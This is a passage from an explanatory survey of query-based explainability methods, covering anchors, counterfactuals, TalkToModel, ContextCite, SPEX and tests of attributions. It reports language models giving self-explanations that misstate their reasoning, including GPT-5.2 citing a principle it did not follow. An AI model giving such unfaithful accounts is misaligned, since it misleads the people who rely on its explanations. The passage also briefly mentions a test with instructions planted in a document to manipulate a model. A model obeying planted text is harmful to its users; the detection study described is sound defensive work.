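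With many features, there are too many possible rules to check, so the program starts with an empty rule and adds to it. It tries adding each feature, estimates the precision of each resulting rule from a sample of queries, and keeps the best. Giving every candidate the same number of queries would waste many of them on poor rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best-paying of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, and playing it means altering the input at random while still satisfying the rule, then checking whether the prediction stays the same.

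Their bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound for each rule's precision. At each step it picks the rule with the highest precision so far and the rule with the highest upper bound among the rest. It makes one query for each and updates their bounds. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.1. In the flat example, it would soon stop making queries for age. Area and station are equally precise, so without the tolerance the algorithm might never finish comparing them.

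The program then looks for the best feature to add to the chosen rule. When a rule seems precise enough, the program makes more queries until the bounds show whether the precision exceeds 0.95. Even for a perfect rule, the program needs at least 59 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident, because a rule with a precision of only 0.95 would still have an almost 5 per cent chance of producing that run. For the flat, two queries would be enough, because only two mixtures satisfy the rule, but a program that samples at random doesn't use this fact.

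A search that keeps only one rule cannot undo a poor first choice. The full method therefore keeps ten rules at each stage and returns the anchor with the greatest coverage it finds. In the experiments, each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Some of these anchors quickly exposed faults. For one photograph, a question-answering system replied "dog" to nearly any question containing the word "What", including one about the floor. However, anchors often apply to few cases. On three data tables with three types of model, they were right for 93 to 99.7 per cent of the new cases they covered, but on average they covered only 1 to 29 per cent of cases. Predictions near a decision boundary need especially long rules. For example, a model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions.

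An anchor also depends on which altered inputs the program tries. With an area of 80 square metres and a station nearby, the flat's price is 420 minus its age, so it would fall below 350 if the building were more than 70 years old. The eight mixtures could not reveal this because the reference is 30 years old. If more than 5 per cent of the ages the program tried were above 70, area and station would no longer be an anchor. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

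### What would change it?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output in a specified way. For example, the earlier one-at-a-time removals show which changes would bring the flat's price below 350. Switching the station to the reference's value lowers the price to 330, and switching the area lowers it to 340, so either change is enough. Switching only the age gives 390, which is still too high.

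The buyer may also want to know how much smaller the flat would have to be for the price to fall to 350. The price is 410 at 80 square metres and 340 at 60, so the program tries 70 and gets 375. It then tries 65 and gets 357.5, and 62.5 gives 348.75. These three queries narrow the threshold to between 62.5 and 65 square metres, and each further query halves the remaining range. The answer is about 62.9. The method works because the price always rises with area.

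When several features can change at once, the program needs a measure of how large a change is. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whose 2017 paper made counterfactual explanations popular, search for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance between x and x′

The number λ determines how strongly the search favours reaching the target over staying close to x. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* that this search uses gradients, so it works only for differentiable models. A program without access to such a model's internals has to estimate the gradient with new queries at every step.

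The choice of distance can change the answer even when the model and the flat stay the same. To lower the price by 60, the flat must either lose about 17 square metres or be 60 years older. Suppose the program measures distance by dividing each change by the feature's typical spread. If the spreads are 20 square metres and 15 years, the distances are 0.9 and 4, so the nearest counterfactual is the smaller flat. If they are 10 square metres and 40 years, the distances are 1.7 and 1.5, so the nearest counterfactual is the older one.

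Blanc and colleagues study a simpler version of the problem, in which the model returns only yes or no and the distance is the number of features that change. The obvious search tries changing each feature alone, then every pair, then every group of three. If there are 100 features and the nearest counterfactual changes three of them, this search can take 166,750 queries, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

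Their algorithm needs far fewer queries for monotone models, in which raising a feature can push the answer in only one direction. Let Δ be the number of changes in the nearest counterfactual. The sensitivity S is the largest number of features that can each flip the answer alone, counted at whichever input this number is greatest. The algorithm then needs about

S^(c·Δ) × log d

queries, where c is a constant. S is often much smaller than d. Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better for monotone models in general.

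The algorithm works because every monotone model is equivalent to a decision tree whose depth depends on S rather than on the total number of features. The whole tree may be too large to build, but the program needs only the branch that the explained input follows and the branches close to it. If changing a single feature flips the answer, the input's branch must test that feature, so the program can ignore features that the branch doesn't test. If the reference's values are the only alternatives, a tree for the flat needs to test only area and station.

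Changing many features at once also helps. Suppose the answer depends on only one unknown feature out of 1,000. Changing them one at a time may take 1,000 queries. If the program changes half of them together, the result shows which half contains the right feature, and repeating this finds the feature in about ten queries. Blanc and colleagues prove that searches in which each new query differs from an earlier one by a single feature cannot achieve this kind of reduction.

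These guarantees do not cover most neural networks, which are not monotone. With 30 yes-or-no features, the program may in the worst case have to try over a billion combinations to find the only one that changes the answer.

The nearest counterfactual may also be useless to the person. A rejected loan applicant can try to earn more but cannot erase an earlier default, so it helps to offer several counterfactuals. Another solution is to let the person choose which features may appear in a counterfactual. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a system that lets users do this and then ask further what-if questions. It also warns that unrestricted questioning lets people copy or game a model. For example, someone who knew the form of the house-price formula could recover its five numbers exactly from five well-chosen what-if questions.

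### TalkToModel

To use these procedures, a person has to know which one to run. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that chooses the procedure based on a typed question. The system works with any classifier for tabular data.

A language model translates the person's question into a small formal language with operations such as selecting rows, changing values, predicting, explaining and finding counterfactuals. To train the language model, Slack and colleagues wrote question templates that the system fills with the data set's feature names and values, producing 20,000 to 40,000 examples. As the language model translates, the system blocks any word that would break the formal language's grammar, so the result is always a valid command.

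The system then runs the operations. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index rose by 10. The system selects these patients and gets their predictions, then raises their body mass index and gets new predictions. The share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent. The user next asks how important body mass index is for "the over thirty group". Special operations retrieve earlier selections and commands, so the system can also interpret a question such as "what if they were twenty years older?" The system inserts the results into prepared sentences instead of letting a language model phrase the answer freely.

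If the question calls for an attribution, the system computes several and picks one. The candidates are KernelSHAP and LIME with four kernel widths. For each candidate, the system adds small random noise to the features with the largest scores and measures how much the prediction changes:

faithfulness = sum over k = 1 to K of the average of |f(x) − f(x with noise in the top k features)|

K is half the number of features, and each average uses 10,000 noisy inputs. With eight features, scoring one attribution takes 40,000 queries, although there are only 256 coalitions. If two attributions score almost equally, the system chooses the one whose ranking of features changes less when the input changes slightly.

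This measure ignores the signs of the attribution scores, so reversing every sign would not change the result. The noise is also small, so the measure favors features that the prediction is sensitive to near the input, whereas Shapley values describe the difference from a reference that may be far away.

Slack and colleagues tested how well language models translated questions into commands, using questions that crowd workers had rephrased. They counted a translation as correct only if it matched the expected command exactly. The best language model was T5 Large, which they had trained for the task. It did better than GPT-J, a larger model that was given only a few examples in its prompt.

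| Data set | GPT-J, best result | T5 Large | T5 Large, new combinations of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 40.0% | 63.5% | 44.6% |
| Reoffending | 42.5% | 66.4% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes | 44.7% | 76.8% | 51.2% |

Both language models are small by the standards of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models could achieve. But they show the kind of error to expect, in which the system misunderstands a question and can still answer it as smoothly as any other, because every translation is a valid command.

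In a user study, 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals answered questions about a diabetes model, half with TalkToModel and half with a popular point-and-click dashboard.

| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct among those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

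The health workers answered about 79 per cent of all questions correctly with TalkToModel, compared with 49 per cent with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. 73 per cent of the health workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, but only 54 per cent of the professionals said the same. One professional preferred to look at the data rather than get an answer within seconds.

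These large differences mainly concern how easily people can get the explanations. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about a certain patient, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the explanation software's output. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions of this kind, which took several steps to answer there. The study doesn't show whether participants could predict what the model would do with a new patient, or notice when it was wrong.

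### Giving language models a larger role

*InterroLang* (2023) adapts TalkToModel to models that process text. It covers three tasks, one of which is detecting offensive tweets. Its best translator identified the right operation for 79 to 84 per cent of the questions users typed. The system can display a clarifying question if several interpretations seem likely or if the user hasn't said which text a question refers to.

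*InterroLang* also tested whether people could guess a model's output after seeing explanations one by one. They guessed correctly in 84 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of explanation, and usually looked at about four explanations first. But only six people took part, and four of them had co-written the paper. In a few cases, the explanations created false trust and led people to the wrong answer.

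Free-text justifications gave the best results in this test. A language model wrote them, and in the basic version it received the text and the label that the explained model had chosen. Such a justification can reveal the label without any information about how the explained model chose it. Counterfactuals did worst, partly because the program that generated them often failed to find a change that altered the label.

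*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to manage the whole conversation. The language model rephrases the user's question, a router passes the question to the tool whose description matches best, and the language model explains the result. Two of the four tools examine the inside of a language model, one retrieves research literature, and one tests for bias by sending the model prompts. If the user asks how a model treats the word "she" without supplying a sentence, the system makes one up. This is convenient, but the answer then depends on a sentence the user didn't choose. The paper demonstrates the system but doesn't measure how often it picks the right tool or whether it helps users.

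Asking a language model for the explanation directly is simpler still. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests how reliable this is for programs that choose actions, for example to cross a grid without falling into a trap. Each prompt described the situation and asked a question such as which action was best or whether the goal was still within reach. Gross and Spieker calculated the correct answers with a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events. They tested three language models with openly available weights. A reasoning model passed 85 per cent of the tests, a medium-sized model passed 70 per cent, and the smallest did worse than random guessing.

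Gross and Spieker chose difficult cases, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use. But they tested only facts that an explanation would have to rely on, and a language model can get these right and still give the wrong reason for an action. If 15 per cent of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that five answers are all correct is 44 per cent. A system that runs queries and reports the results avoids this source of error, provided it has understood the question.

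### When the answers do not fit together

Even correct answers can appear to contradict one another. Suppose the buyer asks several questions about the station.

| Question | What the buyer learns about the station |
|---|---|
| Why does the flat cost 410 rather than 250? | it accounts for 75 |
| What if the flat had no station nearby? | the price would be 80 lower |
| And if a flat of the same age with 60 square metres had none? | the price would be 70 lower |
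| Why 410 rather than 320, the price of the reference flat with a station? | it accounts for nothing |
| What does a station add on average in the city? | 75 |
| How do the city's flats near a station compare with the rest? | they are 75 cheaper |

All six answers are correct, but each uses a different comparison. A buyer who sees only the numbers may conclude that the model is erratic or the software is faulty. The program can prevent this by keeping the same reference until the buyer changes it and by stating the comparison in every answer.

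Changing the explanation method causes similar confusion. Sokol and Flach note that combining several explanation methods in one system can produce contradictory evidence about the same prediction, and that Weld and Bansal did not discuss how to deal with this. TalkToModel could have this problem because the faithfulness score it uses to choose a method depends on the input. It may choose KernelSHAP for one patient and LIME for the next, so that a difference between their explanations reflects the choice of method as well as the patients. In the earlier examples, the two methods gave 65 and 67.5 for the flat's area, even though they used the same eight prices.

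Sokol and Flach avoided such contradictions in their system by deriving every explanation from one decision tree, which was also the model they were explaining. For a neural network, a program could fit a surrogate tree and use it to answer all the questions. The answers would agree with one another but might not match the network. Craven and Shavlik's trees, for example, disagreed with their networks on up to one case in seven.

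Some inconsistencies between answers are easy to detect without further queries. If an anchor guarantees the prediction, every counterfactual must change at least one feature in the anchor. The flat's anchor consists of area and station, and changing either to the reference's value brings the price below 350, so these answers agree. But if the program reports that the price would fall below 350 in a 71-year-old building, that answer conflicts with the anchor, which does not include age. This happens because the program tested the anchor only with ages of 10 and 30. It should either state this limit or search again with a wider range of ages.

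Random sampling can also change the answer to a repeated question. Storing the first result prevents this, and *InterroLang* does so for attributions, but a stored estimate is no more accurate than a new one. If the uncertainty is large, the system should report it along with the answer.

Fluent wording makes all these problems harder to notice. Weld and Bansal cite Derek Koehler's psychological research, which found that people consider a statement more likely to be true once they have seen an explanation for it. The effect is stronger if the explanation resembles earlier ones. A dialogue system that answers every question in the same confident style may therefore increase people's trust with each reply, even when the reply is based on a handful of unrealistic inputs or a misunderstanding of the question.

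## Attributing a language model's output to parts of its prompt

An attribution divides a number among features, but a language model returns text. If a model reads several documents and answers "20 minutes", the program must first choose a number to represent that answer. The features, which are easier to define, are parts of the prompt, such as words, sentences or whole documents. The program removes them by deleting them or substituting a placeholder.

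### From text to a number

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program can therefore keep the original answer, with tokens r₁ to r_m, and calculate how probable that exact answer is after an altered prompt:

log p(answer) = sum over t of log p(rₜ given the prompt and r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

The program gets these probabilities by making the model continue with the original tokens instead of choosing its own. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that random sampling then affects only the original answer, not the scoring. The drawback is that the number depends on the answer's exact wording. If an altered prompt makes the model write "a third of an hour", the log-probability of "20 minutes" falls, although the meaning is the same.

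This calculation requires the model's probability for each token that the program supplies. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get these probabilities, but whether a commercial interface returns them depends on the provider and the model. For a one-word answer, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens are enough. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explained true-or-false answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in this way, using the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

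### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) attributes a language model's answer to sentences in the documents supplied with the question. The program repeatedly deletes sentences at random, keeping each with a probability of one half. Each time, it calculates the probability of the original answer and converts it to log-odds, because a linear model's predictions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It then uses the Lasso to fit a linear surrogate in which most sentences have a coefficient of zero, and takes the remaining coefficients as the attribution.

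ContextCite is essentially LIME with equal weights for all samples, so its surrogate describes the model's behaviour over all selections of sentences, not just those close to the full prompt. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used KernelSHAP's weights instead, the sentences the method found were less influential, especially with few queries.

In one example, 32 queries were enough for 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 queries, one for each coefficient and one for the constant. The Lasso needs fewer because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to k·log d. Explaining an answer with 32 queries takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, but the queries can run in parallel. The same queries can be used to explain any single statement in the answer, using the probability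 of that statement given the text before it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores by measuring how far the answer's log-probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences, and by checking whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still lists both among the existing measures. On three data sets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 queries matched or beat removing one sentence at a time, as well as methods based on attention weights, gradients and textual similarity. In a separate test with instructions planted in a document to manipulate the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time.

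The scores show which sentences led to the answer, not which ones support it. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer as a result, that sentence gets a high score. A sentence that states the right answer can get a low score if the model learned the fact in training and would have given the same answer without the sentence.

Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Sentences in an answer can also depend on each other. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement follows from the first, so the age may not be attributed to the document that gave the year of birth.

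### Two sentences that only work together

Suppose a buyer asks how long the train to the city takes from the station nearest to a flat. One document contains sentence A, "The nearest station to the flat is Ashby", and another contains sentence B, "Trains from Ashby to the city take 20 minutes". The documents mention many other stations, so the model needs both sentences. The first column below gives invented log-probabilities for the answer "20 minutes". The other two columns show pairs of sentences that contribute in different ways.

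| | Both needed | Separate effects | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Only A | −9 | −5 | −1 |
| Only B | −9 | −5 | −1 |
| Both sentences | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score from removing one sentence | 8 each | 4 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| Interaction | +8 | 0 | −8 |

When both sentences are needed, removing either one loses the answer, so one-at-a-time removal gives each a score of 8, although the total gain is only 8. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use a game of this kind in *llmSHAP* to show that such scores need not add up to the gain. Shapley values do add up, but they are 4 for every sentence in all three columns, as are the coefficients of a linear surrogate with equal weights and no Lasso penalty.

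The interaction, calculated as for the flat's area and station, distinguishes the three cases. In the first column, an explanation that includes it would list 0 for A, 0 for B and 8 for the pair, so a person who wants to shorten the prompt would know that keeping only one sentence is useless. In the last column, each sentence contributes 8 alone and the pair has an interaction of −8, so one of the sentences can go. For a prompt with only one of the sentences, the additive surrogate predicts −7 instead of the true −9 when both are needed, and −3 instead of the true −1 when either is enough.

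### SPEX and ProxySPEX

With 100 sentences there are 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of up to five, so a program cannot test every possible interaction. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, relies on the assumption that only a few interactions are large and that these involve few features. It describes the model's output as a sum of the same terms that OddSHAP uses. There is one for each group of features, and it changes sign whenever the program removes or restores a member of the group. For the example in which both sentences are needed, the sum is

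v = −7 − 2·s_A − 2·s_B + 2·s_A·s_B

where s_A is −1 if sentence A is present and 1 if it is absent, and s_B works in the same way.

SPEX chooses its altered prompts so that the terms fall into a limited number of bins, and each bin gives the sum of its terms. Since few terms are large, many bins contain only one large term, but the sum doesn't show which group of features that term belongs to. To find the group, SPEX repeats the queries with certain features switched from present to absent or vice versa. The term changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features. Switching one feature at a time would reveal the group but require a repetition for each feature, so SPEX chooses the switches using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. A few dozen repetitions are then enough to identify a group of up to about five features among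 100, even though smaller terms disturb the signal.

With the settings in the paper, the number of queries is roughly

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n

for n features, which gives about 25,500 queries for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000. Ten times as many features therefore need only one and a half times as many queries, but even the smaller number is expensive for a large model.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering data sets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They measured faithfulness by the surrogate's R² on new random deletions. For long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20 per cent more faithful than methods that give one score per feature. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary. In the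 review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX found the interaction between "never" and "fails", whereas the other methods gave each word a separate positive score.

They also examined an altered version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but the interaction shows only that these words together push the model towards the wrong answer, not how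 it came to respond to them this way.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of features had a large term, the smaller groups formed by leaving out one feature usually had large terms too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, this was true of more than 80 per cent of such smaller groups on average. Boosted trees learn this pattern well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model with random deletions, fits boosted trees to the outputs and reads the interaction terms off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep the trees' accuracy.

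Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n queries for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. Across four data sets, ProxySPEX was on average 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a linear surrogate fitted with the Lasso. SPEX often did no better than the Lasso with so few queries, so a linear surrogate can be a better choice than a method that looks for interactions but has too few queries to find them reliably.

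ProxySPEX works less well if a large interaction occurs without the smaller terms. For example, the earlier model that returns 1 if exactly one of two features is present has a term for the pair but none for either feature alone, so nothing indicates which feature the trees should split on first.

Later work supports the assumption that few interactions matter. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions were enough to reproduce a language model's output closely for every possible combination of deletions. With ten features, 3 per cent would still be about 30 interactions, which is a lot for a person to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions the comparison with human annotators. The HotpotQA annotators marked the relevant text but not which parts of it worked together,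 so their marks can confirm that SPEX found the right text but not the right interactions.

### Words, phrases or sentences

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users divide a prompt into features themselves. In its example, GPT-4o mini is asked whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer doesn't want raw meat. The model correctly advises against it. With sentences as features, the two sentences containing these facts got the highest scores, but the user could not tell whether the fact that tartare was the only dish had affected the answer. The user then made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate features, and these also got high scores.

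The explanation's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This score measures how quickly the prediction changes, relative to the percentage of words affected, as the program removes or restores features in order of importance. Some improvement is expected, because smaller features let the program remove the decisive words without removing the rest of the sentence. Four experts later compared explanations based on users' own divisions with those from two automatic methods, and preferred the users' versions 64 per cent of the time. They chose the explanation they found most helpful, which is not necessarily the most accurate.

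Dividing a sentence can also change its total share. In the train example, sentences A and B each have a Shapley value of 4. If the program splits A into two phrases and the model needs both, the two phrases and B only work together, so each of the three gets 2.67. Sentence A's total rises to 5.33 and sentence B's falls to 2.67, although the prompt and the answer are the same.

Effects are also harder to estimate for single words than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less well when the units were words. They suggest this is because an answer may depend on many words, and because words depend more strongly on one another. *TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates Shapley values for individual tokens from random samples. It reports closer agreement with human judgements than existing methods, but a person's view of which words should matter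 is not evidence of which words the model used.

### When the interface returns only text

Without probabilities, the program has to compare the answers themselves. Naudot and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar that embedding is to the original answer's. This allows for differences in wording, but it can hide important differences in content. For example, "20 minutes" and "40 minutes" are similar phrases, even when only one is correct.

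Boyle and colleagues instead check whether each answer satisfies a rule, such as containing "no". They request ten answers to each altered prompt and estimate the probability of satisfying the rule as the proportion that do. If the true probability is one half, ten answers give a typical error of 0.16.

Random answers can also stop Shapley values from adding up. With two features, A and B, the value of A alone is added in A's share and subtracted in B's, so it normally cancels. But if the program queries the model once for each share and gets 0.3 and then 0.5, the sum of the shares is wrong by 0.1, because each value has a weight of one half. Naudot and colleagues prevent this by storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it. The shares then add up exactly and the program needs fewer queries, but an unlucky first answer stays in the calculation.

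Another option is to have a second language model judge the altered answers. *MaxShapley* (2025) finds that judging whole answers repeatedly makes attributions unstable. Its method breaks the original answer into key points, has the judge score how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from these scores. This is more stable and takes less computation, but it shows which sources support the answer rather than which ones the model would have needed to produce it.

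*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) handles closed interfaces by training a separate network on the embedded sentences of prompts and answers and using it as a surrogate for the language model.

### Asking the model to explain itself

The explanation method that needs the fewest queries is to ask the model for its reasons, which takes at most one more query and works with any interface. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani et al., 2026) compares such self-explanations with query-based methods on the task of deciding whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the small open-weight model Llama 3.1-8B each gave a decision, a score for every feature and a changed pair of records that should reverse the decision.

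The scores depended heavily on how the prompt asked for them. Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings from three prompts using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The models' scores for whole fields were often almost unrelated to their scores for the words in those fields. The scores also disagreed with the changes the models made to reverse a decision. Only about a third of the fields ChatGPT-5 changed were among those it had scored as most important.

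Teofili and colleagues conclude that query-based methods are significantly more trustworthy but too expensive to use routinely with language models. Their test for feature scores somewhat favours these methods because it removes features and measures the effect, which is how the methods compute their scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because asking for an explanation can make the model's predictions worse. The test for proposed changes is harder to dismiss because it checks the explanation directly, by applying the change and seeing whether the decision reverses.

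Their own method, Ellmer, combines the two approaches. It collects the features that self-explanations from several prompts rank highest, then runs a query-based method on only those features. This gave explanations of comparable quality for as little as a tenth of the cost. But Ellmer may never test an important feature that the self-explanations leave out.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of people and asked for decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's decision in a similar case from the same data, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

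gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, for example, the gain is 25 per cent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

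These results are compatible with those of Teofili and colleagues, because a written explanation can state a general rule that helps predict other cases even if the model cannot assign consistent scores to individual words. But Mayne and colleagues did not give the predictors any query-based attributions, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of explanation would have helped more.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The explanation sounded reasonable, and only a query with an altered input showed that the model did not follow the principle.

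## Testing attributions on known rules and human tasks

GPT-5.2's explanation was easy to test because it stated a principle that implied what the model should do in other cases. An attribution is harder to test. If a program attributes 65 thousand of a flat's price to its area, nobody can look up the true figure, because it depends on the reference and on the rule for dividing interactions. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, note that without true attributions, most tests can only roughly rank the methods.

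Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They delete the highest-scoring features and see how the output changes, retrain the model without those features, or build a known rule into a model and check whether the attributions match it.

### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, the program removes features from the input in order of their scores, starting with the highest. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) writes the output after k removals as

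Deletion(k) = f(x with the k top-ranked features set to the reference)

and takes the area under the resulting curve as the score. A low score is good, because it means that the output fell quickly. An insertion test starts from the reference and adds the features in the same order, so a high score is good. The table applies both tests to the flat, using the average of the four prices instead of the area.

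| Order of features | Prices during deletion | Average | Prices during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| station, area, age | 410, 330, 270, 250 | 315 | 250, 320, 390, 410 | 342.5 |
| area, station, age | 410, 340, 270, 250 | 317.5 | 250, 310, 390, 410 | 340 |
| age, area, station | 410, 390, 320, 250 | 342.5 | 250, 270, 330, 410 | 315 |

The order beginning with the station does best on both tests. But the tests use only the order of the scores, so Shapley values of 65, 20 and 75 do exactly as well as one-at-a-time scores of 70, 20 and 80, even though the latter add up to the wrong total.

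The result also depends on how the test fills in removed features, as Covert and colleagues found with images of digits. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image network and found that the deletion test ranked the methods differently depending on the fill. They prove that the fill matters even for linear models. The best ranking of features is by coefficient times value if the test sets removed features to zero, but by coefficient if it adds random noise. In the house-price model without the product term, area comes first with zeros because 3 × 80 is more than 40 × 1, but the station comes first with noise because 40 is more than 3.

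Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 fills, but this is because the test mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image look normal to the network. The test starts with an image that contains only the fill, and 80 per cent of the score came from images very unlike natural ones. Picard and colleagues also found that the network assigned high confidence to some class for most images made only of fill, and that none of the usual fills both removed the information and kept the images realistic. They propose generating a fill that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive, which improves the trade-off but requires access to the network's internals.

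*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents an attribution method that directly optimises the deletion and insertion scores used to test attributions. For this method, a high score shows that the optimisation worked, but it is not independent evidence that the attribution is right.

### Retraining without the top features

When deleting a feature lowers a model's output, the cause may be the lost information or just that the altered input is unlike the training data. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) is meant to separate these two causes. It removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Incomplete inputs are no longer unusual for the new model because it was trained on them.

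But the new model is different from the one being explained. In the earlier example of two identical features, the original model uses only x₁, so a correct marginal attribution ranks x₁ first. After ROAR removes x₁, the new model can use x₂ instead without losing accuracy, which makes the correct ranking look worthless. The test also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a new model for every ranking and every number of removed features.

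The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that both ROAR and most tests without retraining rank attribution methods inconsistently. A method that does well when the test removes the most important features first may do badly when the test removes the least important first. Sarpong and Commey also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have found different methods to be the most faithful.

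The faithfulness of attributions can depend more on the data than on the method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on groups of models that were about equally accurate on the same data. It measured faithfulness with a rank correlation that is about 0 for random attributions. On Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71, but on wine quality they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. The paper attributes the lower scores to correlations among the wine data's 11 chemical features.

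### Planting a rule

If researchers build the model themselves, they know which features it uses. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews to use at most ten words for any review. LIME found more than 90 per cent of these words on average, using 15,000 samples per explanation. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. The measure counts how many of the right words appear in the explanation but doesn't test their weights.

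Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each showed one kind of behaviour. They derived the correct scores by replacing features with a reference value, usually zero. The table shows the mean squared errors of three query-based methods.

| Behaviour of the network | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
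| One feature changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| All conditions must hold (AND) | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| One condition is enough (OR) | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

All three methods were right about the weighted sum but made errors when features interacted. Lee and colleagues explain KernelSHAP's poor results by saying that its linear surrogate doesn't suit non-linear models. That can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP's regression gives the exact Shapley values when it uses all the coalitions, and permutation sampling estimates those same values. KernelSHAP's larger errors therefore probably come from using too few coalitions, which is easy to fix with ten features.

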